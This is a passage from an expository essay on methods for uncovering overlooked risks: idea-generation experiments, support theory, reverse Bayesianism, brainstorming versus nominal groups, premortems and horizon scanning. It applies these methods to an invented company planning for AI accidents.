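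Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, describes a test that did take quality into account. Students imagined they were on a committee dealing with the university's parking shortage and wrote down every action they could think of, with no time limit. Other people rated the usefulness of the pooled actions. A typical student produced 11.2 actions, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates, while the pool contained 25 that good.

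About two-thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was writing about at the time. Only 7% suggested improving the trolley and bus services, the highest-rated idea. Missing the best idea matters more than producing a short list, since any one person will list fewer ideas than a large group, and a committee can choose well without seeing 25 parking schemes.

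Paying students for their ideas made little difference in a follow-up experiment. Gettys offered some students up to a dollar for each good action and others 50 cents for each action of any kind. Those paid for quality did about as well as an unpaid group, and those paid for quantity did somewhat better, but everyone still produced only two or three good actions. The students' median estimate was that they had missed about three good actions, when they had missed more than 20. Gettys compares this to high blood pressure, a disease whose sufferers don't know they have it. People estimate how many ideas are left using the same memory search that failed to find those ideas.

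### What prompting recovers

People can often recognise a good hypothesis that they failed to think of. The Oklahoma group used this fact to build an early version of a tool for raising considerations. The task was to list a student's possible majors based on some of the courses the student had taken. The university's 166,858 enrolment records provided a true probability for every answer, which is rare in this field.

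The researchers built the aid by asking people to name as many majors as they could for each single course, then storing the pooled answers in a computer. For each new combination of courses, the computer displayed the majors that people had linked to enough of those courses. Participants made their own list first and could then add majors from the display.

| Chance that the list included the true major | Without the aid | With the aid |
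|---|---|---|
| Students | 47.7% | 57.0% |
| Professional curriculum advisers | 50.6% | 60.3% |

A participant who listed every major with at least a 2% chance, as instructed, would have reached 88.9%. The aid therefore closed about a quarter of the gap to that score for both groups. People's ideas that were not on the computer's list added less than one percentage point in total, so the list alone would have done about as well as a person using it. This task had a limited number of majors, and many people could supply the answers, but a safety team looking for a new kind of accident may find nothing relevant in the pool of ideas.

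Prompts that take less effort also help. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested several in three further experiments in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*. People listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they had category names to work through, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. Sample objectives helped less, as did a challenge without the warning. The warning's success seems slightly at odds with the fault-tree experiment, where the instructions also mentioned that the list was incomplete. But the car students had a different task, because they had to assign a number to "other" and weren't asked to search for what was in it.

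Examples can even narrow a search. Gettys and colleagues asked people to identify a place where visitors don't stay long, the smells are unusual and the gates open only in business hours. People told that it might be a bakery tended to suggest restaurants and flower shops, while those told that it might be a rubbish dump suggested chemical plants and public toilets. The researchers then asked some participants for a place that fitted the clues "for another reason", and the bias almost disappeared among those who found one. A team that begins with somebody else's list of AI risks could easily use the same instruction.

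### Longer lists and higher probabilities

Adding items to a list changes the estimates as well as the list. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a branch of the fault tree more important when they saw it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a general account of this effect. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of hypothesis A rather than B is then

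P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. If A splits into two exclusive parts, A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

because naming the parts reminds people of evidence that the general description did not bring to mind.

Suppose "an accident" has a support of 2 and "no accident" has a support of 8. The judged chance of an accident is 2/10, or 20%. Then the description changes from "an accident" to "an attack by a hostile user, a faulty update, or some other accident", and the three parts have supports of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The judged chance rises to 3/11, or 27%, although both descriptions cover the same events.

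The higher figure is more accurate only if the original estimate was too low. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of over 90%. But splitting unnatural causes in the same way raised that estimate from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of under 10%.

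In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) found that detailed scenarios can have the same effect on professionals. Companies and governments use scenario exercises to loosen people's attachment to a single expected future, and Tetlock tried them on experts considering the futures of Canada and Japan. As the experts worked through more detailed ways each outcome could happen, they raised the probabilities of many outcomes without lowering the others enough to compensate, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures could add up to well over one. In the rest of the book, the open-minded experts Tetlock calls foxes forecast better than their single-minded colleagues. Here they were more prone to the error, apparently because they found it easier to take each new story seriously.

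An exercise can therefore make a forecast worse while making a team more aware of the risks. Suppose the staff of the invented company spend a day writing scenarios. They discover the runaway loop of orders, but the vivid stories also lead them to raise their estimates for the three listed causes of an accident from 10%, 5% and 2% to 20%, 15% and 10%. If the first estimates were accurate, the expected Brier score for those three causes worsens from 0.052 to 0.061, even though the staff now know about the loop and can guard against it.

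The simplest way to make the probabilities add up to 1 is to divide each by their total. Four exclusive futures at 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 1.5, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.40, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.13. But this doesn't change the ratios between them, so a future rated too likely because its story is gripping is still rated too likely relative to the others. A team could also write down its estimate of the total risk before the exercise and compare it with the sum afterwards. The fault-tree results suggest that the earlier figure may be too low, and Tetlock's results suggest that the later one may be too high, so neither is automatically the better estimate.

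### Making room for a new possibility

Suppose a forecaster has considered only two explanations for a fault, A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4, and a colleague then suggests a third, C. The forecaster must then decide how much to lower the probabilities of A and B to make room for C.

Ordinary Bayesian updating covers the opposite case, in which evidence rules a possibility out. Whatever C had goes to A and B in proportion to what they already have, so the ratio between them stays the same. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, argue for running this backwards when a possibility appears. If p is the old probability and p* the new one, then

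p*(A) / p*(B) = p(A) / p(B)

If the forecaster gives C a probability of 0.1, A and B share the remaining 0.9 in their old proportions:

- A: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- B: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- C: 0.10

The ratio of A's probability to B's is 1.5 both before and after C is discovered. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, chiefly that discovering C gives a person no reason to change their preferences between bets that depend only on A and B. The rule doesn't determine how probable C is, so the forecaster has to estimate that some other way.

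The car experiment is a rough test of whether people behave like this. Students who saw the full tree put the battery ahead of the fuel system by 1.37 to 1, and those who saw the first short tree by 1.40 to 1, so the extra branches hardly changed that ratio. But the starting system's lead over ignition was 1.35 to 1 on the full tree and only 1.04 to 1 on the second short tree. Among the mechanics, the battery's lead over the fuel system was about 4 to 1 on the full tree and 2 to 1 on the short one.

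The rule also has to be applied carefully when the old list had a catch-all. If the forecaster had started with A at 0.54, B at 0.36 and "other" at 0.10, and C turned out to be the whole of "other", then A and B should not change. The company's forecaster is in a similar position. The 83% left after the three listed causes was the chance of avoiding those three accidents, not of avoiding every accident. The 8% for the runaway loop should therefore come out of that 83%, and the figure for hostile users should stay at 10%. Scaling everything down would wrongly cut it to 9.2%.

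The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Then someone suggests something you had never thought of, that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This should make an affair seem less likely to you relative to an innocent friendship.

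A defender of the rule could answer that the party is a third explanation. The ratio between the probabilities of "affair" and "friends with no party to plan" can stay the same, even as most of the probability moves from both to the party. That reply works less well for another of their cases, where the discovery is a new distinction that cuts across the old possibilities. You are wondering whether a foreign film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and then realize that its language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner has simple tastes and would choose a film with easy language, which you associate with thrillers.

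To put invented numbers on this, suppose you first gave thriller and comedy 50% each. You now think there is an 80% chance that the language is easy. You give a thriller a 70% chance if it is easy and 30% if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller becomes

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 1:1 to about 1.6:1, though you have learned nothing new about the film and no third genre could account for the change.

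One could still defend the rule by splitting the change into two steps. The forecaster first becomes aware of the distinction and keeps the ratio fixed, then updates in the usual way on what they already knew about the owner. But the forecaster sees only the combined result, which the rule doesn't determine. The rule may be most useful as a starting point. The forecaster scales the old probabilities down in proportion, then checks whether the new possibility explains away the evidence for one of them in particular. For example, if the company had blamed hostile users for a burst of strange orders, the discovery that two AI systems can trigger each other should lower the probability of that explanation more than the probabilities of the others.

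## Group brainstorming and the premortem

Most of the people in those experiments worked alone, and each found only a fraction of what all the participants found between them. Brainstorming is meant to remedy this by having several people think together in a room. Psychologists have tested it since the 1950s.

### Osborn's rules and the first test

Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularised brainstorming in the book *Applied Imagination*. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, summarise the rules:

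- Produce as many ideas as possible.
- The wilder the ideas, the better.
- Improve or combine ideas that other people have suggested.
- Don't criticise.

Osborn claimed that the average person who follows these rules can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

Four people will nearly always produce more ideas than one, so a fair test of group brainstorming has to compare a group of four with four people working separately. Researchers call the separate people a nominal group, and they pool the four lists and count each idea once. If four people list ten ideas each and 12 of the 40 are repeats, the nominal group has 28 distinct ideas, and a real group has to produce more than 28 to show that talking helped.

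Taylor, Berry and Block ran the first such test in 1958, giving people 12 minutes to brainstorm either alone or in groups of four. The nominal groups, formed by pooling the ideas of four people who had worked alone, produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups, the opposite of what Osborn had claimed. In 1987, Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

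Most of these experiments counted ideas, and the results for quality are less clear. Nominal groups scored higher in all six experiments that added up the quality ratings of every idea, but a longer list gets a higher total even if its ideas are no better. Experiments that measured average quality, the number of good ideas or the number of original ones gave inconsistent results, sometimes within the same study.

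*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups: A Meta-Analytic Integration* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991), a later meta-analysis, looked at when real groups fall furthest behind people who work without interacting. The loss was larger when groups were bigger, when an experimenter was in the room, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them down. It was also larger when groups were compared with people in separate rooms than with people who sat together without interacting, so the mere presence of others seems to account for some of the loss.

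### Free riding, fear and waiting

According to the review *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, researchers spent three decades trying to explain why real groups do so much worse. Diehl and Stroebe tested three possible reasons in four experiments. People in a group might free ride, leaving the work to others because nobody will know who contributed what. They might fear that others will judge their ideas, despite the rule against criticism. Or they might lose ideas while waiting for someone else to stop talking, which researchers call production blocking.

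The first experiment tested for free riding. Forty-eight boys aged 15 to 17 at a school in Tübingen, Germany, had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. The researchers told some boys that each boy's own output would be assessed, and others that only the combined output of four boys would be.

| Average for four people | Distinct ideas | Good ideas |
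|---|---|---|
| Real group, assessed individually | 32.3 | 3.0 |
| Real group, assessed together | 23.7 | 2.0 |
| Nominal group, assessed individually | 84.3 | 13.3 |
| Nominal group, assessed together | 64.7 | 5.7 |

Individual assessment raised output, so free riding probably reduces the number of ideas somewhat. But even with individual assessment, nominal groups, whose members worked alone, produced more than two and a half times as many ideas as groups that worked together. Whether the boys worked alone or together accounted for 83% of the variation in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment for only 8%.

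Diehl and Stroebe counted an idea as "good" if it got the top mark on a five-point scale for either originality or feasibility, and at least the second-best mark for the other. Average quality hardly differed between the conditions, so the nominal groups had more good ideas mainly because they had more ideas. The number of good ideas correlated so strongly with the total number of ideas (0.82) that Diehl and Stroebe stopped rating quality and measured only the number of distinct ideas in their other three experiments.

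Fear of judgement also reduced the number of ideas, at least for people working alone. Thirty-six psychology students averaged about 47 ideas per topic when nobody was watching, and about 26 when they believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror or that psychology classes would watch them on video.

But this doesn't show that fear explains why groups do badly. If group members already hold back because they fear each other's judgment, then adding outside judges should reduce the output of groups less than that of people working alone. In the third experiment, with 64 students, the threat of judges and a video cut the output of nominal groups by 22% and that of real groups by 13%. This difference is in the predicted direction but far from statistically significant, with only two groups in each condition. Overall, nominal groups still produced about twice as many ideas as real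 ones (82 against 41).

The last experiment created production blocking without a group. Sixty students, four at a time, spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of four lights. When one student spoke, a sensor lit that student's light on all four panels, and the light went out after 1.5 seconds of silence. Diehl and Stroebe told some students to speak only when no other light was on, and others to ignore the lights.

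| Setting | Had to wait their turn? | Could hear the others? | Distinct ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same room | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | No | No | 106.0 |

Students who had to wait for a light to go out produced less than half as many ideas as students who didn't, even though they sat alone, heard nobody and knew that the other students couldn't hear them. Neither fear of the other students nor distraction by what they were saying can explain that difference. Each condition had only three groups of four, but the differences between waiting and not waiting were large enough to be statistically significant.

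Four people in separate rooms have an hour of speaking time between them, while a group has 15 minutes. This could make the comparison unfair, but Diehl and Stroebe reply that the groups didn't use all the time they had. Talk filled only 73% of the session in the last experiment, and groups usually ran out of ideas before the end. For an employer, the comparison is fair anyway, because both arrangements use an hour of paid time.

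### How waiting loses ideas

The simplest explanation would be that people forget their ideas while they wait. Diehl and Stroebe doubted this, because forgetting should be worse for people who have to listen to others, and being able to hear the others made no significant difference. They suggested instead that waiting stops people from having the next idea. An engineer at the invented company from earlier sections might go through the following steps in a meeting about what could go wrong:

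1. The engineer thinks that a supplier's AI system might send a garbled order.
2. A colleague is talking about stolen passwords, so the engineer silently repeats the idea in order to remember it.
3. Short-term memory holds only a few items, and repeating the idea leaves little room to ask what the company's own system would do with a garbled order.
4. The colleague finishes and the engineer mentions garbled orders. The next thought, that the two systems might answer each other in a runaway loop, never comes.

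In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx tested the effect of such delays in three experiments with people working alone at computer terminals. Their theory, which *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* calls Search for Ideas in Associative Memory, is that people call up a cluster of related knowledge and draw several ideas from it before moving to another. An interruption can make them lose the cluster and any ideas they hadn't yet drawn from it.

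Diehl and Stroebe also suggested that a person alone in a room with a microphone feels obliged to fill the silence, while a person in a group can relax and let somebody else talk. Their experiments can't separate this explanation from the memory explanation, because students who had to obey the lights could also relax while another student's light was on.

Either way, the remedy is to let everyone produce ideas at the same time. The simplest way is to have people write them down. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1974 experiment by Street, in which groups of three produced more ideas when each person wrote down their own than when they dictated them to a member who recorded them. In electronic brainstorming, people type at the same time and can read the others' ideas on a screen when they choose to. This keeps a possible advantage of working in a group, since one person's idea may prompt another's.

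That advantage seems smaller than one might hope. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl found that even the most successful remedies only raised people in groups to the level they would have reached working alone. They think people keep holding brainstorming meetings because of an "illusion of group effectivity". In 1987, Diehl and Stroebe had advised people to develop ideas alone first and then meet to discuss and evaluate them.

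### What pooling can and can't find

Pooling separate lists works because different people think of different things. If each person has a probability q of listing a particular idea, and people's lists are independent, the chance that at least one of n people lists it is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In Gettys's parking experiment, about two-thirds of students thought of the car park, but only 7% thought of the best idea, better buses. A nominal group of four such students would have a 99% chance of listing the car park but only a 25% chance of listing the buses. The group would need 32 people to have a 90% chance of listing the buses.

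The formula overstates what a real safety team is likely to find, because colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose 7% of engineers would think of the runaway loop, and all of them have worked on automated trading. A company could then pool the lists of 32 web developers without that experience and still not find it, because q is zero for each of them. Adding one person from a trading firm might help more than adding another 32 web developers.

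### The premortem

A person who can see a flaw in a plan may still keep quiet, especially if the person who wrote the plan is in the room. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem partly to deal with this. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the steps that Klein gave in a 2007 article:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
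3. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally leave out from politeness or for political reasons.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The private writing in step 3 is the remedy Diehl and Stroebe recommended for production blocking. People still take turns in step 4, but by then their ideas are on paper, so nobody has to keep them in mind.

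Gary Klein's *PreMortem Method of Risk Assessment* dates the method to 2007, but it seems to be a few years older. McDermott (2023), writing for the American research organisation MITRE, remembers Klein leading a premortem about two decades before 2022. McDermott had forgotten what the project was but remembered how the exercise got everyone talking. At a class in 2022, Klein handed out the workshop agenda, gave people time to read it, and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, though McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events, and the silence turned out to be part of the lesson.

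Klein's examples, as Collins retells them, are of the same kind. In a premortem on software for military air-campaign planners, a previously silent team member said the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. In another premortem, somebody pointed out that a research project would not have a business case ready in time for a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned this problem during a 90-minute kickoff meeting.

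At least one person on the team already knew about the laptop problem, but it wasn't in the plan. A premortem may be very good at getting people to say what they know, but much less good at finding problems none of them has thought of. A company may need to do both. Experiments with volunteers are likely to understate the benefit of getting people to speak up, because a student who criticises a stranger's plan doesn't risk offending a manager.

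### Where the 30% comes from

Articles often say that premortems make people 30% better at finding the causes of failure. The figure comes from an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), but its meaning changed as people repeated it. Collins compares the 1989 paper with Klein's 2007 article, which cites only that paper as research.

| | Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) | Klein (2007) |
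|---|---|---|
| What people did | Imagined that an event had certainly happened, instead of that it might happen | Imagined that an event had already happened |
| What rose by about 30% | The number of reasons they gave | The "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" |
| Quality of the reasons | Not assessed | Described as correct |

The paper doesn't support the popular version. Suppose a team that thinks its plan might fail gives ten reasons, and a similar team that assumes its plan has failed gives 13. The extra three could be the most important on the list or just variations on the other ten. The count alone isn't enough to tell which. It also isn't evidence that any of the reasons is correct, since nobody knows the true cause of a failure that hasn't happened.

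In Collins's account, the 30% came from treating the outcome as certain rather than possible. This suggests that the useful part of a premortem leader's announcement is "the plan has failed", and that setting the scene in a particular future year may add little. A leader who instead says "imagine that the plan might fail" removes the certainty that the experiment tested.

### Later tests of the premortem

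Collins describes the academic literature on premortems as thin, and much of it measures people's confidence in a plan rather than the ideas they produce. In an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, using one of five methods. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

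Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, and they often are. But the experiment had no independent measure of how good the plan was. A fall from 80% to 60% makes confidence more accurate if the plan has a 55% chance of working, but less accurate if it has a 90% chance. The fall also doesn't show that the students had found anything missing from the plan.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, used a smaller plan, a university's email telling people to change their passwords within five days after a possible security breach. In the first experiment, 53 students imagined that the plan had failed, imagined that it had succeeded, or did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure. In the second, 43 students did a premortem either alone or with some group discussion. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in how well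 they felt they understood the plan, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers conclude that the method led to better idea generation, but they report only ratings of confidence and understanding, not a count of ideas.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), the largest of these projects, found a side effect. Gandhi, working with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then listed reasons for a bad outcome, and others did a "preparade", listing reasons for a good one. Comparison groups either listed reasons without being told whether the outcome was good or bad, or listed nothing.

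The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with the preparade. But people doing a premortem were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to act to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

These were individuals thinking about personal goals, so it isn't certain that a project team would do the same. If it did, an AI company's premortem might mostly list outside causes, such as hostile governments and careless customers, and include little about the company's own decisions, such as shortening its testing. Outside causes can still be useful to list, because the company may be able to prepare for them. But after the usual question, a leader could reasonably also ask, "Which of our own decisions caused the failure?" Gandhi and colleagues did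 not test this addition.

### The torpedo experiment

One experiment comes much closer to measuring whether premortems find risks that matter. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, compared premortems with brainstorming on a task taken from a real project with a known outcome. As Collins describes the design, the researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two methods, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously had only a contact fuse.

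Senior faculty members then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. They also checked each team's list for "black swans", the potentially catastrophic events that the historical project had missed.

The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks, suggested better changes to the plan, and were more successful at finding the black swans. The last measure combines coverage with later importance, because the reference list consisted of risks that were missing from a real plan. It is much better evidence than a count of reasons or a drop in confidence. Some of the engineers may have known the torpedo's history, but random assignment should have spread them fairly evenly between the two methods.

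The result comes from a single case and roughly 20 teams. The experiment also compared the premortem with traditional group brainstorming, which usually does worse than people writing alone. If the premortem teams followed Klein's procedure, they wrote down their reasons privately before they spoke. The improvement could then have come from the writing, from imagining failure as certain, or from permission to criticise, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A better test would add a group of people who write down risks separately, without being told that the project has failed.

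Practitioners' reports are more enthusiastic but harder to interpret. Miller, writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes leading a team that reviewed strategies and concepts for the US Defense Department from 2002 to 2007. In a couple of dozen reviews, the team and the officials who commissioned the reviews always learned something new from a premortem. This evidence at least concerns real plans and missing considerations, but the team didn't compare the premortem with another method. Experienced reviewers might have learned something new from any extra hour spent looking for problems.

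### Appointed and sincere dissenters

An older way to get criticism into a meeting is to appoint a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against the plan. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) compared people playing this role with people who really disagreed with the majority. The sincere dissenters stimulated more thinking, and more original thinking, in the rest of the group. One possible reason is that people feel less need to reconsider their view when they know their critic is acting.

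Nemeth measured the ideas people produced during a discussion, not whether those ideas revealed a flaw in a real plan. Still, the result suggests that a company with a genuine sceptic on staff should invite that person to the meeting instead of asking a supporter of the plan to play the sceptic. A premortem avoids some of the problem because everyone has to explain the failure, and the private lists give a real sceptic an excuse to speak.

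### Using these methods for AI risks

A company that wants to know what could go wrong with an AI system can use this procedure with reasonable confidence. It can ask people to imagine that the system has already caused a serious accident, have them write separate lists of possible causes before anyone speaks, and then hold a discussion to combine and judge the results. The evidence is strongest for writing separate lists, because it comes from many experiments on different topics. The whole procedure takes little more effort than an ordinary meeting.

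The size of the benefit is much less certain. The students in Tübingen were suggesting ways to reduce unemployment, a subject on which anyone can have an opinion. Someone who comes up with twice as many suggestions about unemployment won't necessarily find twice as many serious faults in an AI system, where the limit may be technical knowledge instead of time to talk. The torpedo engineers had that knowledge, but they were adding a known type of part to a familiar weapon, while AI developers often have to plan for behaviour that no earlier system has shown.

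Researchers could find out by repeating the torpedo experiment with an AI product that failed in a way its makers didn't foresee. As in the test on old crises described earlier, they would have to limit the length of each team's list and choose a case whose outcome the participants didn't already know.

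## Horizon scanning in conservation and biosecurity

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of issues that are not yet widely recognised. It usually covers a whole field, whereas a premortem looks for flaws in one plan, using what one team already knows. William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge has led a yearly scan for new threats and opportunities in wildlife conservation since 2009, so its early lists can now be compared with what happened next.

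Sutherland started the scan after biofuel policies caught conservationists by surprise. In his 2006 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush announced a programme for introducing biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harms, which became clear only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) write in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that the field was unprepared, but might have seen the problem coming if anyone had been looking.

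### From 96 issues to 15

The scan adapts the Delphi method, which was originally used to make numerical forecasts with a panel of experts. The experts give their judgements separately and anonymously, learn what the others think and why, and then judge again. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the group. Sutherland's version adds a meeting between the two rounds of scoring.

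The latest scan had 26 participants, a mixture of scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the following steps:

1. Each participant submitted two to five little-known issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. They found these in their own research or by asking their contacts, about 700 people in all, and submitted 96 issues.
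2. The organisers removed six issues about current shifts in funding, which were outside the scan's scope, and merged two pairs of duplicates. That left 88.
3. Participants privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. Different people received the list in different orders, because scorers tire towards the end. The organisers then converted each person's scores into ranks.
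4. The organisers cut the list to 35. They normally dropped any issue that more than 55% of participants had heard of, but anyone could argue for keeping a well-known or low-ranked issue. One issue survived this way.
5. Each participant investigated four or five issues that other people had submitted.
6. In September 2025 the group discussed the 35 issues one at a time, and everyone scored each issue again after its discussion.
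7. The 15 issues with the best median ranks made the final list.

People look for ideas separately over a long period and meet only to judge them, so nobody loses an idea while waiting to speak.

One issue on the final list is that weight-loss drugs could reduce demand for beef, and therefore for pasture. Another is the plastic fibre-optic cable that some military drones trail behind them. Abandoned cable in Ukraine may total 2,900 km for every kilometre of front line, enough to trap and kill birds and mammals. People outside the panel suggested these two issues and three others, which together make up a third of the final list. The panel might have missed all five if it had not consulted anyone else.

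### What became of the first list

In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed how the 15 issues from the first scan had developed. Five had become much more important, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile devices to collect environmental data. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. Changes in denitrifying bacteria, which convert nitrogen compounds into gas, were among the issues that did not grow. Sutherland and Ockendon write that "almost all" of the issues increased in importance. The share was 11 of 15, or 73%, which is a good result but less than "almost all".

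*Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice*, by Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, describes three ways the reviewers judged importance. The reviewers wrote a short review of each topic, tracked how many scientific and news articles mentioned it before and after the scan, and held a Delphi-style vote on how much its importance had changed. They also repeated a 2010 survey of conservation organisations. In 2010, 77% had not heard of microplastics, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat, and 31% had not heard of using mobile devices as sensors.

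The survey is the best evidence that the scan found something new. Microplastics turned out to matter, but most of the organisations that would later have to deal with them were unfamiliar with the issue. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the scans identified microplastics and cultured meat about six years before they drew public attention.

The other measures are weaker. Article counts measure how much attention a topic gets rather than how much harm it does. Sutherland led both the scan and the review, and the vote relied on experts' opinions, as the original selection had. It would also be useful to follow the issues that people submitted in 2009 but voted off the list. If 70% of those had also grown, the voting would have done almost nothing to pick out the issues that would grow.

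It is also hard to know how to count a warning that people acted on. The 2016 scan included the danger of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the sea ice melted. In 2021 an international agreement came into force that prevents such fishing for at least 16 years. Sutherland and colleagues say they can't determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that the purpose of scanning is preparedness, not accuracy. This is reasonable, but an organisation that wants to know whether its scan was worth doing would then need to record which decisions the scan changed.

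Broad topics cause a different problem, which is that many different developments could count as a success. Another 2016 entry was artificial superintelligence, and the 2026 scan reports that it has developed rapidly. But the developments it describes are mostly ordinary uses of AI in conservation, such as identifying species and processing sound recordings. It also raises the concern that money will go to large organisations that can do research remotely, and that local knowledge and field skills will suffer. Sutherland and Ockendon prefer specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, because many people have already heard of the vague ones and find them hard to respond to.

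### Issues that a scan missed

The 73% is the share of listed issues that grew. The scan's coverage could be much lower. If, for example, 40 conservation issues were obscure in 2009 and important by 2019, and the list included 11 of them, its coverage would be about 28%. In 2020 Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland wrote that researchers still needed to consider the issues that scans had missed.

Listing the issues a scan missed is hard because it is only fair to count those that showed some sign at the time. Kemp and colleagues give an example from bioengineering scans held in 2017 and 2020. The 2020 scan listed electronic probes that mimic nerve cells and might give people new senses. All the underlying research dated from the previous three years, so the 2017 panel could hardly have known about it.

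Another approach needs no hindsight. Two separate panels could scan the same field at the same time, and the overlap between their lists would give a rough estimate of how many issues there are to find. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. If each panel lists 20 issues and five appear on both lists, the estimate is

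20 × 20 / 5 = 80

so each panel has found about a quarter of the total. The method assumes that the panels are independent and that every issue is equally easy to find. In practice both panels will tend to find the same obvious issues, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. It also can't count issues that neither panel had any chance of finding.

### Two scans of bioengineering

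The bioengineering scans used the procedure from the conservation scans. The first was *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017).

| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, all based in the UK or US | 38, from six continents |
| Long list | 70 issues | 83 issues |
| Shortlist for discussion | 34 | 41 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 |

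Both scans tried to collect issues of similar breadth, because a broad topic contains many narrower ones and tends to score higher than any of them. The 2017 organisers circulated an example at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research", meaning research that could help or harm people, was too broad, and a single symposium on it was too narrow. Changes in the regulation of one type of risky experiment were at the right level. For the invented company in earlier sections, "AI accidents" would be too broad, while "ordering systems that trigger each other" would be about right.

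The 2017 list correctly identified reusable platforms for making vaccines and treatments against new pandemics as important, but wrongly placed them among the issues most relevant in more than ten years. By May 2020, as Kemp and colleagues note, many of the candidate vaccines for Covid-19 came from platforms developed for other diseases. The list would have helped a reader choose what to investigate, but relying on its dates would have led them to put the subject off. The organisers had warned that the dates were a subjective and fuzzy measure.

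The final lists also deliberately omit some serious risks. The 2017 panel excluded the danger from small groups of malicious people with better access to biological tools because specialists already discussed it widely, and it excluded other issues as too broad or too far off. Wintle and colleagues stress that these issues were a poor fit for the exercise, not less important. A safety team that treated a horizon scan as its complete list of risks would therefore miss some of the best-known ones.

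### An idea that only one person understands

Panels score issues for novelty, but the newer an idea is, the fewer members can tell whether it is plausible, and an issue needs good scores from many members to reach the final list. For example, an engineer from a trading firm might submit the runaway loop of orders to a scan of AI risks and find that nobody else on the panel sees why it matters.

The procedure partly deals with this by having two or three people, usually non-experts, research each shortlisted issue before the meeting. The person who submitted the issue can also answer questions. But this help comes only after the first vote, which removes more than half of the issues. In that vote, the loop would have only a short written summary to support it.

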